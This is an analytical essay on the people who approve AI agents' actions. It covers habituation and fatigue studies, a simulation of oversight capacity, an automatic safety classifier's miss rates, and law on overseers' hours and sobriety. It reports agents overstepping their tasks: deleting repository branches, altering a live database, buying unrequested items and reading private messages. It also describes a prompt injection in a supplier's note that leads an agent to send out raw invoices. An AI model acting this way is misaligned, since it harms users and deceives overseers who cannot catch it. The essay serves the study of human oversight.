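The evidence for habit is better, though it comes from simpler requests. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier computer security research, which found that few people read or understood the permission screens shown when they installed an app, and that people tended to accept consent notices that looked familiar. How well a warning worked also depended strongly on its design, which is hard to explain if people ignore warnings because they are worn out.

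Slow change over months also points to habit rather than fatigue, because it persists despite many nights of sleep. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents for open-source projects, covering 11,429 reviews over seven months. The share of reviews that ended in approval rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half (many of the others only left comments). The average number of comments on particular lines of code fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. The approval rate for code written by people in the same projects did not rise over the period.

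The agents' code may have improved, in which case reviewers were right to approve more of it. Yu and colleagues dispute this explanation because a reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the date did. But each reviewer gains experience over time, so statistics can only partly separate the two. A later study of code review, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), also found signs of habituation in what reviewers did, but no decline in the language of their comments.

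A small laboratory study suggests that people's suspicion of an agent can fade quickly. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes made hidden mistakes and sometimes made mistakes that an automatic test exposed. Straight after an exposed mistake, participants found and fixed the next hidden one in 12 of 24 tasks. When the agent had done one task correctly in between, they did so in 1 of 11. The second figure comes from only six people, but fatigue seems an unlikely explanation, because people whose attention had run out should not have regained it on seeing a mistake and lost it again after one success.

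Salerno and colleagues interviewed one person who found reading and approving each request exhausting, and another who clicked through repeated requests without looking closely. The English radiologists who flagged fewer mammograms as a session went on could also have been getting tired, or could have come to expect the next image to be normal.

Fatigue and habit need different remedies. Tired approvers need breaks, shorter sessions and perhaps a rule against approving anything irreversible late at night. Rest won't change a habit of clicking yes, so approvers who have formed one need fewer harmless requests, and requests that look different when the risk is different. On present evidence habit seems the larger cause, but breaks are easy to arrange, and long periods of monitoring and lost sleep impair people in any case.

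Companies could test whether fatigue affects approvals by planting harmless test commands for the same people at different hours over several weeks, including just after breaks and weekends. Their published accounts of real incidents don't help. Anthropic gives examples from its internal log, including an agent that deleted branches of a shared code repository and one that tried to alter a live database, but it doesn't say who was watching, at what hour, or how many requests that person had already approved.

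### Requests that leave out the danger

An alert approver with no bad habits can still approve a dangerous action if the request doesn't reveal the danger. Hossain and colleagues give the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note mislead the agent into copying the raw invoices into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so the approver could recognize the problem only by remembering the user's instruction and knowing how the agent made the file.

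They tested four kinds of request on 80 volunteers, 20 for each kind. Every volunteer judged 12 proposed actions, six of them unsafe.

| What the request contained | Unsafe actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, the user's instruction and a log of every step | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
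| The same facts, with the steps that matter linked and the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Volunteers with the short description approved more than half of the unsafe actions. The session lasted about 20 minutes and half of the requests were unsafe, so neither a long day nor a run of harmless requests can explain this result. Most of the improvement over the short description came from giving volunteers more facts. The further improvement from arranging the facts well could be chance, since the adjusted fall in unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a fall of 19.7 to a rise of 3.8.

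Better requests take longer to read. At the median times, 200 short requests would take about 54 minutes and 200 of the best ones about 110 minutes. The volunteers also rated the two fullest versions as considerably more demanding. A company that improved its requests without reducing their number could give approvers another reason to stop reading them.

More checking doesn't guarantee that people find the fault. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants received finished code that had passed basic tests, which they knew didn't cover everything. They could read the code, run it on their own examples or question the agent. They did some checking of their own in 65 of the 71 tasks with a hidden mistake, but only 28 ended with the mistake fixed.

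In one task, the agent's code had to add up a customer's charges, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not expose this, and neither would testing a cancelled charge, though that is a sensible test. A participant had to spot the error in the code, or test a charge with an equal refund and notice that the balance was not zero. Across all the hidden mistakes, participants produced evidence that exposed the mistake in 35 tasks, but in five of those they looked at the evidence and missed what it meant.

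Participants seldom knew they had missed something. In 34 of 43 failed tasks, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Like the naval operators who searched sonar images through the night, they would have been poor judges of which of their decisions needed a second look. The time they spent was a better sign of whether they had fixed the mistake. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed it and 5.8 minutes on the others, though finding and repairing a fault takes time.

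Participants fixed 27.8% of hidden mistakes in the first half of the session and 51.4% in the second, after the researchers showed them how their first three solutions had turned out. Practice may explain some of the gain, and the six short tasks were much less work than a full day. Still, the gain is the opposite of what we would expect from depletion, and it suggests that approvers benefit from learning what they let through, which few approvers of real agents ever find out.

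In the same team's interviews with 12 regular users of AI, some people said they skipped checking on purpose. One, who knew at the time that it was wrong, called it a problem of discipline. Others realized only later that they hadn't checked, for instance when an article the AI had cited turned out not to exist. People who were rushing to meet a deadline or doing work they thought unimportant checked least. Checking less can be a reasonable use of time if the work really is unimportant, but the approver has to judge its importance correctly.

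### A model in which more oversight is less safe

If each request wears the approver down a little, asking about harmless actions leaves less attention for dangerous ones. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates this effect. In the simulation, software gives each action an agent proposes a risk score. Actions that score below a threshold go ahead, and the rest go to a person. The escalation rate is the share of actions sent to the person.

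The person's reliability, meaning the chance of catching a dangerous action, depends on how many requests they have already had:

reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, load − capacity))

Load is the number of requests so far, and capacity is the number a person can handle before their reliability starts to fall. With a capacity of 25, reliability is 1 at the 25th request, 1 − 0.02 × 20 = 0.6 at the 45th, and 0.2 at the 65th, after which it stays at 0.2.

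Turan looked for the escalation rate at which the fewest dangerous actions got through, using 125 actions that a coding agent might propose.

| Capacity | Best escalation rate | Dangerous actions let through at that rate | Dangerous actions let through if the person sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The row for a capacity of 25 is easy to check roughly. If the person sees all 125 actions, the first 25 reviews have a reliability of 1, the next 40 average 0.59, and the last 60 have 0.2. The average is

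(25 × 1 + 40 × 0.59 + 60 × 0.2) ÷ 125 ≈ 0.48,

so the person would miss about 52% of dangerous actions if they were spread evenly. The simulation's 57% is a little higher, presumably because of where the dangerous ones fell in the list. At an escalation rate of 64% the person sees 80 actions, and the same sum gives an average reliability of about 0.65. They would miss about 35% of the dangerous actions they saw. The rest of the 42% comes from dangerous actions that the software let through without asking.

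All of this follows from a curve that Turan assumed and did not measure, as the paper states. The curve also doesn't include any recovery. If a short break restored the person completely after every 25 requests, or if five people reviewed 25 each, reliability would stay at 1 and the safest policy would be to send them everything. So the model supports sending fewer requests only where an employer can't provide breaks or more reviewers.

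The 125 actions are also unusual because Turan chose hard cases. Turan counted 83 of them as dangerous, but 52 of those only needed a person's approval, and a careful approver might rightly allow many of them. Nobody would get into the habit of saying yes if two thirds of the requests were dangerous, so the model represents depletion but not habit. Three versions of a language model, told to act as reviewers with different attitudes to risk, agreed only moderately on which actions were dangerous. The most relaxed called 87 actions safe, and the most cautious called 45 safe.

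No one appears to have fitted such a curve to real approvers. The closest evidence comes from Anthropic's testers, who caught about 17% early on and about 5% after 50 requests. In the model, a person with a capacity of 25 starts by catching everything and still catches half at the 50th request. If real approvers start as low as the testers did, a company has more to gain from making requests easier to judge than from finding the ideal number to send. The model's general warning still holds, because overloading approvers makes it easier for someone to sneak a harmful action past them.

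### Whether oversight degrades the overseer

A 2026 survey of nearly 1,500 American workers popularized the phrase "AI brain fry", meaning mental exhaustion from using or overseeing more AI than one can cope with. About 14% said they had experienced it. The survey relied on self-reports, so it can't show whether overseeing AI exhausted these workers or whether people in demanding jobs are both more tired and more likely to oversee AI. It also didn't measure whether exhausted workers approved worse decisions.

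Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue more broadly in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". Approving an agent's work well requires skill in the work itself, but someone who hands the work to an agent gets less practice and so becomes less able to recognise a bad result. Beginners may never acquire the skill. The argument extends Bainbridge's older point that operators of automated industrial systems lose the abilities they will need when the machine fails.

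Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop, though they don't show that it has occurred. Companies can use people's approvals to train later versions of an agent. If tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, training could favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which would make careful approval even harder. This could happen without any developer intending it.

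Most of their evidence on lost skill concerns people who used AI for writing, coding or learning, and they describe some of it as initial. The coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues bears on the argument more directly, and its results are mixed. Beginners in Python, the language used, fixed 16.7% of the hidden mistakes, while advanced programmers fixed 57.1%. So if using agents erodes programming skill, it should make approvers worse at catching mistakes. But people who often delegated work to agents did no worse than people who seldom did. They also did no better, which counts against the hope that approvers will adapt with experience. The experiment had only 36 participants, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

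Mitchell and colleagues propose many remedies. Some deal with tiredness, such as enforced breaks and sharing long tasks among several people. Others are meant to preserve skill, such as regular practice without AI and rotation between assisted and unassisted work. Yu and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers so that no one handles too much of the agents' code, and taking a second look at long runs of approvals by one reviewer.

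Role separation would stop people from approving work they benefit from. A programmer who wants to finish by five loses time with every refusal. A colleague with no stake in the deadline would have less reason to approve a command without scrutiny. But the colleague would also have to learn what the task was and what the agent had already done, and someone interrupted 50 times a day would soon have their own motive for saying yes. Role separation seems practical for a few serious actions, such as changing a live database, but hopeless for every command.

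Deliberate friction means making the approver think before answering. The approver might have to give their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, or state what assumption the approval rests on. But friction can also become routine, and a question that makes someone stop the first time may get a stock answer by the thirtieth. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge early evidence that people dislike systems designed to stop them relying too heavily on AI, so a company that added a lot of friction might lose customers to one that didn't.

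Planted errors are probably the most useful item on the list, because an employer could respond to a missed one with a break, a change of task or training. They would also make harmful-looking requests more common, which should weaken the habit of approving everything. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of surveillance and that employers could use the results to judge performance. Fear of being judged might lead some approvers to refuse anything odd, which would hinder the work somewhat.

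These remedies come mostly from research on other kinds of work, and the paper does not test them on people who approve agents' actions. None of the remedies involves checking whether an approver is sober, and the law limits what an employer may do about that.

### Fewer requests and automatic checks

The companies that make agents have mostly chosen instead to ask people less often. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in Claude Code for individual and small-team subscriptions. In this mode, the agent can read files and edit those inside the project without approval. A second language model evaluates the riskier actions using the user's messages and the agent's commands. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, so they can't influence its decision. If the second model blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue or asks the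 user.

The automatic check stopped 89% of the planted commands that the 1,053 testers faced, while the testers stopped 13.6%. The check blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and testers blocked only 6 that the check had allowed. Anthropic also graded real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. That comparison is weaker because users chose their own mode, possibly to suit the task, and a language model did the grading.

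The check did worse in an earlier test on 52 dangerous actions, collected by Anthropic, that its agent had really attempted while trying to be helpful. The check missed 17% of them, or about 9. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

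Users know what they meant, so a person should have the advantage in these cases. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reads every request, and it still recommends human review of risky changes to important systems. Whether to use auto mode therefore depends on how carefully a particular person reads requests when nobody is testing them, which most people probably overestimate.

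In principle, an automatic check could also weaken the habit of saying yes. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, 5 of them dangerous, and the check blocks 83% of the dangerous ones and wrongly blocks 0.4% of the rest, as in Anthropic's tests. It would block about four dangerous actions and four harmless ones. If the agent referred all of these to the user, about half of the requests should be refused, compared with one in 200 if the user reviewed every action. Each request would be worth reading, but the user would never see the dangerous action that the check let through.

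It is less certain whether people then look harder. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people who didn't work in software supervised an agent through a simulated day. The agent attempted 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group was asked to approve each action. For a second group, a model let 8 harmless actions through and referred the other 10. A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, allowing each, forbidding it or requiring the agent to ask first.

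The first group blocked 60% of the actions that went beyond the task, the second 54% and the third 40%. The second group's requests were more selective (7 of 10 went beyond the task, against 7 of 18 in the first), but this did not make people more suspicious. The group with rules chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions still came back to them. They approved two thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about, perhaps because having set rules made them feel protected.

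Despite these results, fewer requests might still help people who face hundreds. People in the first group spent an average of just over two minutes in total on their decisions, so most probably had little time to get tired or form much of a habit. Some may also have liked the extra actions. Nearly all participants let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, a harmless step that the task didn't require. Yan also recruited some of the third group later than the other participants, which weakens comparisons with that group. The experiment does show that a company can't assume people will use the attention it saves them.

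Fewer requests also change the user's role. Someone who approves every command has a chance to follow what the agent is doing, while someone who gets one request an hour is more like the remote assistant of a self-driving car. Claude Code goes back to asking the user about individual actions after its automatic check has blocked three in a row or twenty in a session. By then the agent has probably run into difficulty, and the user may have been doing something else for hours. If there is no screen on which to ask the user, as might be the case overnight, the program stops.

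## Which overseers the law covers and what employers may test for

A few recent laws regulate the condition of people who oversee automated machines, by limiting their hours or requiring them to be sober. The European Union's AI Act covers many more kinds of overseer but requires only that they be competent. Employers can set stricter rules, but any tests they use to enforce them are subject to constitutional, disability and privacy law that developed around train crews, customs officers and mill workers.

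### Three rules on the overseer's condition

In August 2025 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed Part 108, rules for drones that fly beyond the sight of the people in charge of them. According to Inside Unmanned Systems' *New BVLOS Rule Proposes Comprehensive Pathway for Routine Operations*, companies making the riskier kinds of flight would appoint an operations supervisor, responsible for compliance and staff readiness, and a flight coordinator to oversee individual flights. Neither would need a pilot's certificate. The supervisor would also be responsible for making sure training is adequate, according to Autonomy Global's *White Paper Part 108 NPRM* (2025).

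The FAA's proposed rule for drones flown beyond visual line of sight would make companies, rather than individuals, mainly responsible for safety. According to the law firm DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025), companies would have to ensure that their staff are qualified and fit for duty. NAAA, a trade association for agricultural pilots, reports that the proposal's restrictions include a 50-hour limit on the duty week. That is a little stricter than the limit for American nuclear operators on 12-hour shifts, who may average 54 hours a week.

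Part 108 was still not final on 3 December 2026. The White House's regulatory office had been reviewing it since 10 July, and Congress had set a deadline of 7 December, according to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*. The limits on hours may well remain in the final rule. When the FAA reopened the proposal for comment early in 2026, it asked only about how aircraft detect one another and who gives way, as AVweb's *FAA Reopens Part 108 Comment Period on BVLOS Rule* reports. A senior transport official later said that the final rule would closely match what was already public, according to FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules*. The rule's requirements on alcohol and drugs are less clear. Unless it prescribes how to check fitness for duty, companies could choose their own methods, from breath tests to asking people how they feel.

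Germany checks the person more closely. Its ordinance on remote driving, Bundesministerium für Verkehr's *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge* (2025), runs from 1 December 2025 to 30 November 2030. It covers people who steer a vehicle from a control station, using screens and a data link. The law treats them as the vehicle's driver, and they must be at least 21, work directly for the vehicle's keeper and steer from within Germany.

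The remote driver must pass an alcohol breath test before working hours. The control station must then continuously check that the driver is present and attentive, following the EU's standard for drowsiness and attention warnings in cars. If the driver seems inattentive, the station gives a warning. If the driver doesn't react, the vehicle must stop in as safe a place as possible and switch on its hazard lights.

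These checks suit a job in which a lapse can cause a crash. The ordinance allows a total transmission delay of 0.2 seconds before the vehicle has to slow down. At the maximum speed of 80 km/h, the vehicle travels 4.4 metres in that time. If the driver's attention lapses for half a second, the vehicle travels another 11 metres.

The ordinance is weaker on drugs and hours. The fitness check covers only attention and alcohol, so a driver who has smoked cannabis could pass it by watching the screen. On hours, drivers and keepers must follow whatever driving and rest rules already apply. EU law requires drivers of heavy lorries to take a 45-minute break after four and a half hours of driving, but most ordinary cars fall outside that law. Local authorities can partly make up for this when they approve an operating area. *Fernlenk-Verordnung ermöglicht teleoperiertes Fahren*, a guide by the law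 firm CMS, says they may set conditions on control-station staffing, such as an additional safety supervisor.

The ordinance also requires keepers to have independent researchers study how remote driving affects the driver. They must submit interim reports every year and a final report 36 months after the vehicle's registration, so the first final reports are due in December 2028 at the earliest. These could start to provide the evidence on tired remote staff that American companies have not published. They will include less about people who only advise a self-driving car, because the ordinance leaves Germany's separate provisions on self-driving vehicles unchanged.

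California adopted new rules for self-driving vehicles on 28 April 2026, announced in the state Department of Motor Vehicles' *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The rules are strictest for test drivers, who sit in the vehicle. Anyone convicted of driving under the influence in the past ten years cannot become one. The adopted text also requires test drivers of heavy trucks to follow truck drivers' limits on hours and join a drug and alcohol testing programme. If they break the programme's rules, the company must remove them immediately.

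California's DMV distinguishes a remote driver, who performs some of the driving in real time, from a remote assistant, who gives a car information or advice. According to its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the DMV revised both definitions to match an industry standard after companies objected to its first version. Heavy Duty Trucking reported that under the proposed rules, remote drivers and assistants of commercial vehicles would have to meet any applicable requirements for commercial drivers, including limits on hours. Whether those limits apply to assistants is open to dispute, because they were written for people who drive, and companies insist that their assistants do not drive.

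Companies seeking a permit for driverless vehicles must also describe their remote operations to the DMV. The description must cover what triggers a request for help, how fast remote assistants respond, what data they see, their training, and the average and maximum connection delay. It does not have to cover their rest, hours or sobriety. Like Senator Markey's report on remote assistants, the requirements focus more on connection delays than on the assistants' alertness.

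| | Part 108 (proposed) | Germany | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| People covered | Drone operations staff | Remote drivers | Test drivers of heavy trucks |
| Hours and rest | 50-hour duty week and other limits | Existing rules on driving and rest | Truck drivers' limits |
| Alcohol | Company ensures fitness; method not settled | Breath test before working hours | Testing programme |
| Drugs | Company ensures fitness; method not settled | Not part of the fitness check | Testing programme |
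| Attention at work | Not settled | Continuous automatic check | Driver must stay aware of the road or actively monitor the vehicle |

### Competent, but not necessarily awake

The AI Act applies its main oversight duties to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess whether someone can repay a loan. Article 14 requires companies to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret and override the system's output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need.

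Neither article mentions hours, rest, alcohol or drugs. A bank could assign loan reviews to a trained employee who has the power to overrule the software but has been awake for 20 hours, and still meet the literal requirements for competence, training and authority. A lawyer could argue that nobody can oversee a system effectively while exhausted, and that "necessary support" includes a tolerable schedule. That reading is sensible, but a regulator would find it much easier to penalise an employer for a missing training record than for an overseer's lack of sleep.

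Harmonised standards, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act, could settle the question, but there is no clear sign that those on human oversight will cover rest or sobriety. The duty to support awareness of automation bias is a modest safeguard by itself, since many of the rested students in Berlin followed a wrong diagnosis despite a warning to check.

For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, the Act requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, except in some policing, border and asylum work. This gives some protection if one of them is unfit, without anyone having to find out which.

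The EU postponed the oversight duties for high-risk systems in July 2026, as the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that the Act lists by use, such as recruitment software, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

General employment law already fills part of the gap in Europe. Under the Working Time Directive, most workers must have at least 11 consecutive hours off in every 24, a break in any working day longer than six hours, and an average week of no more than 48 hours. Night workers whose jobs involve special hazards or heavy mental strain may not work more than eight hours in any 24. Employers who organise work in a set pattern must also take account of the need to relieve monotonous work, and a good deal of monitoring is monotonous. But countries may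 exempt managers and others who control their own time from many of these limits, and some senior engineers might qualify.

US federal law sets no maximum working hours for most adults, but it requires employers to protect their own workers from recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious physical harm. This duty offers customers little protection from an exhausted engineer who deletes their records, because the deletion does not usually endanger a colleague.

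### How courts and legislatures limit testing

The American idea of safety-sensitive work owes much to two Supreme Court decisions of March 1989. *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* concerned federal rules under which railways tested crews for alcohol and drugs after serious accidents or certain safety violations. The Court held that taking blood, breath or urine for these tests is a search, for which the Fourth Amendment normally requires a warrant or at least some suspicion of the individual.

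The Court upheld the tests anyway. Their purpose was to prevent accidents, not to collect evidence for prosecutions, and railway workers already accepted close regulation of their jobs. Most importantly, a train crew could do great harm before a supervisor saw any sign of impairment, because "even a momentary lapse of attention can have disastrous consequences". The regulator had also counted at least 21 significant accidents involving alcohol or drugs between 1972 and 1983, in which 25 people died.

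In *National Treasury Employees Union v. Von Raab*, the Court narrowly allowed the Customs Service to test employees who sought jobs intercepting drugs or carrying firearms. The service had no record of accidents comparable to the railways', and only 5 of about 3,600 people had tested positive. The majority considered the possible harm serious enough to justify testing without such a record. Justice Scalia, who had supported the railway tests, dissented because the government could not point to a real problem that the customs tests would solve.

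The Supreme Court of Canada took a view closer to Scalia's in 2013. Irving, a paper company in New Brunswick, had begun random breath tests of workers in safety-sensitive jobs at its mill, selecting 10% of them over a year. Irving had evidence of eight alcohol-related incidents in 15 years. No one tested positive in the first 22 months, which could mean either that the tests deterred drinking or that there was little drinking to deter. The Court upheld an arbitration board's ruling against the tests. To justify them, the employer needed both a dangerous workplace and evidence of an increased risk, such as a general problem with alcohol at the mill.

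The Irving decision concerns a policy that an employer imposed unilaterally on a unionised workforce. Employers in that position can still test workers on reasonable suspicion, after a serious incident, or as part of an agreed return to work after treatment. Governments have more freedom. In 2024 a Canadian federal appeals court upheld a regulator's requirement for random tests of certain nuclear workers.

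In the United States, the Fourth Amendment limits testing by private employers only when the government requires or strongly encourages it. Other laws matter more to most companies, including the Americans with Disabilities Act. The federal agency that enforces the act considers an alcohol test a medical examination. An employer may therefore require a current worker to take one only if it is job-related and consistent with business necessity, which usually means having objective evidence about that worker. Dangerous work can justify broader testing. In 2013, for example, a federal court allowed U.S. Steel to randomly test probationary workers at a coke plant for alcohol.

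The same Act does not count a test for illegal drugs as a medical examination. It therefore restricts breath tests, which measure alcohol in the body at the time, more than urine tests, which can detect drugs taken days earlier.

Some states have restricted cannabis tests for this reason. Since 2024 California has barred most employers from penalising workers for using cannabis off duty and away from work, or for testing positive only for the inactive metabolites that cannabis leaves behind. Employers may still forbid impairment at work, and the law exempts the building trades and tests that federal law requires. New York also protects off-duty use, and generally requires an employer to observe specific signs of impairment before acting. Washington State protects job applicants, except those applying for safety-sensitive positions in which impairment at work presents a substantial risk of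 death.

### A database change at 11 p.m.

Suppose an engineer named Ellen works for a private payroll company in California. She got up at 6 a.m., worked from 9 a.m. to 6 p.m., and had wine with dinner. At 11 p.m. her phone shows a request from a software agent to delete an old table from the company's live database. She approves the request from her sofa. The table turns out to contain tax records that the company still needs.

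None of the three rules on drones, remote driving and self-driving vehicles applies to Ellen. If she worked in the EU, the AI Act's oversight duties would probably not apply either, because an agent that maintains a payroll database is not normally a high-risk system. The Working Time Directive might apply. Unless she were exempt, approving the deletion at 11 p.m. would restart her 11 hours of rest, and she could not begin work before 10 the next morning. Few employers are likely to restart the rest period for a tap on a phone, but the directive contains no general exception for short tasks. The nuclear rules, by contrast, exempt unscheduled telephone work of up to about half an hour.

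Her company may forbid her to approve anything after drinking. Random breath tests would be hard to justify under disability law, because work on a payroll database does not pose the physical dangers of work in a coke plant. They would also be hard to carry out, because someone would have to bring the equipment to her home at night. A test on suspicion requires signs of impairment, and nobody saw her. By the time her colleagues discover the loss, the alcohol will have left her body. A urine test for cannabis might find only inactive metabolites, which the company could not use against her and which would not show whether she had been high at 11 p.m.

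A California case involved someone in a similar job. Barbara Luck, a computer programmer at the Southern Pacific railway, lost her job in 1985 after refusing an unannounced urine test. A jury awarded her damages, and in 1990 a state appeals court upheld the award, ruling that the railway's interest in safety did not justify testing a programmer. California's highest court has since made privacy claims against private organisations somewhat harder to win, so Ellen might not get the same result.

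If Ellen worked for a government hospital, its testing would also have to satisfy the Fourth Amendment. In *Harmon v. Thornburgh* (1989), a federal appeals court rejected random drug tests of government prosecutors. It reasoned that a single slip by a train driver or an armed officer can do irreversible harm before anyone can intervene, whereas a prosecutor's mistake usually has to get past other people first. On that reasoning, the hospital's case for testing Ellen depends largely on whether it could restore her deleted table before anyone relied on it, so keeping backups would weaken that case.

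### A post, a shift and a supervisor

Fitness-for-duty programmes are designed for workers who have a defined post, a defined shift, and a supervisor who can see them, as they do in a control room. The table shows which measures depend on each of these conditions and what an employer can still do when the overseer is someone like Ellen.

| Assumption | Measures that depend on it | What remains for an approver at home |
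|---|---|---|
| A defined post | Random testing, hiring tests, training for the role | A list of accounts with permission to approve |
| A defined shift | Tests and declarations before work, limits on hours, rest periods | The time of each approval |
| A supervisor who sees the worker | Tests on suspicion, fatigue assessments, observation | A video call, if the worker accepts one |

Losing the defined post matters least. Ellen's contract may not mention oversight, but the company's software records which accounts can approve changes to the database, and managers could turn that list into a roster of overseers. It might be longer than they expect, since companies often give permissions freely and rarely take them back.

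Logs are a poor substitute for a set shift. They record that Ellen approved something at 9:15 a.m. and again at 11 p.m., but not that she got up at six or spent the evening caring for a sick child. She also has no set start time at which she could take a test. California law protects off-duty cannabis use, so it also matters when she is on duty. If she smokes cannabis at 8 p.m., expecting no more work that day, and a request arrives at 11, it is hard to say whether she was off duty when she smoked. A company can reduce this uncertainty by naming one person on call each night and sending all requests to that person.

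Logs cannot replace a supervisor who sees the worker. A brief video call might reveal slurred speech but is unlikely to reveal moderate fatigue, and an engineer working from bed has good reason to leave the camera off. Remote assistants for self-driving cars also oversee machines from a distance, but they mostly work set shifts in offices with managers present, so an employer can apply nearly all the traditional measures to them.

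### Whether approvers do safety-sensitive work

The argument for treating some approvers as safety-sensitive is that the harm they can cause does not depend on where they work. A person who approves a change to a hospital's drug-dosing table could injure more patients than one tired nurse. *Skinner*'s reasoning about invisible impairment applies more strongly to someone working at home, because no supervisor is there to notice anything. The newest American nuclear rules already cover people who never enter a plant but direct work that affects its safety. Extending the category to these approvers would also give a careful company a stronger legal basis for alcohol tests and, in some states, cannabis tests.

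The category could easily become too broad, however. Millions of people may soon approve the actions of software agents, and most of those actions involve editing files, booking meetings or running tests. If an employer could call anyone with an "approve" button safety-sensitive, it could demand urine samples from much of its office staff. There is also no record of harm like the railway accidents in *Skinner*. Companies' accounts of incidents with agents don't record whether the approver was drunk, high or exhausted, so an employer in Irving's position would have almost no evidence to show an arbitrator.

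Random alcohol testing would not work well either. Even at nuclear plants, a random test is unlikely to fall on a shift when someone is drunk, and an overseer who doesn't work shifts would be even harder to catch. The tests also don't detect tiredness or a habit of approving whatever comes up for review.

Defining the category by actions would answer most of these objections. A company could list the changes that might kill or seriously injure someone and that no one could undo in time, and let only a small group on scheduled duty approve them. Those people would have a post and a shift, and could have a supervisor, so the arguments for testing train crews would fit them reasonably well. Changes to Ellen's payroll table would not be on the list, so she would keep her privacy at home. Someone would still have to draw up the list correctly, which is difficult because a dangerous change can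 look ordinary until it goes wrong.

### Testing the work instead of the body

For everyone else, employers could check or redesign the work. A readiness test seems the most direct replacement for a drug test. Reaction tests detect lost sleep well, but the evidence that they predict mistakes in approving a written proposal is much weaker, because sleepy people in the experiments often reasoned or searched as well as alert ones. Nobody appears to have set a passing score by testing approvers on their own work.

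False alarms are a second difficulty. Suppose that 5% of approvers are impaired on a given evening, and that a test flags 80% of them and 10% of those who are fit. Out of 1,000 people, it would flag 40 who were impaired and 95 who were fit, so about 70% of those flagged would be fit. That is acceptable if a colleague simply takes the next request, but not if a failed test goes into someone's personnel file. People could also cheat by responding slowly on purpose when the employer records their normal speed. An American employer would also have to take care that the test did not amount to a medical examination and did not unfairly exclude people whose disability or medicine slows their reactions.

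A cap on approvals per hour would limit hurried work, though it would not have stopped Ellen, who had one request all evening. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers typically spent 33 seconds on the most informative requests. At that pace, an approver could judge about 109 an hour with no pauses, while a cap of 30 would leave two minutes for each. The right number is unknown. Requests above the cap would have to go to another person, an automatic check, or a queue that would put pressure on the approver the next day.

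A delay would have helped. If irreversible changes proposed after, say, 9 p.m. had to wait until morning, it would not matter whether Ellen was tired, drunk or impatient, and the company would not need to find out. For work that can wait, this is probably the best substitute for testing. It delays some work by hours, and it needs an exception for emergencies, which an engineer who wants to go to bed might use too freely. The company could require a second approver for every exception and review the exceptions each year, much as nuclear plants review waivers of their work-hour limits.

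The second approver helps most if their judgement is independent. If two people each miss 30% of dangerous changes and their misses are unrelated, together they will miss only 9%. But the second person may assume that the first has checked, and if both are in California at 11 p.m., both may be tired. A colleague in a time zone where it is mid-morning would be a better choice.

An irreversible action may look less alarming than a reversible one. Deleting a table is reversible if the company has a backup and has tested that it works, but sending 10,000 payslips to the wrong addresses is irreversible.

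Planted requests measure whether people are actually examining what they approve. Suppose that a fit approver misses 10% of them and an impaired one misses 50%. With three planted requests in a session, the chance of missing at least two is

The result for the fit approver is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, or about 3%, and the result for the impaired one is 3 × 0.5² × 0.5 + 0.5³ = 0.5, or 50%.

That would be a useful warning during a long session. It doesn't suit people who approve two or three things a day, because planted requests would outnumber the real ones. The software must also block any planted request that someone approves, or the test could cause the harm it is meant to prevent.

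An alert for implausibly fast approvals needs no extra requests and uses data the company already has. People read about four words a second, so someone who approves a 120-word request after three seconds has not read it. The software could respond immediately by showing the request again. But an engineer may recognise a familiar command at a glance, and people who know about the alert can wait 30 seconds while looking at something else. The alert would also miss approvers who read slowly because they are drunk.

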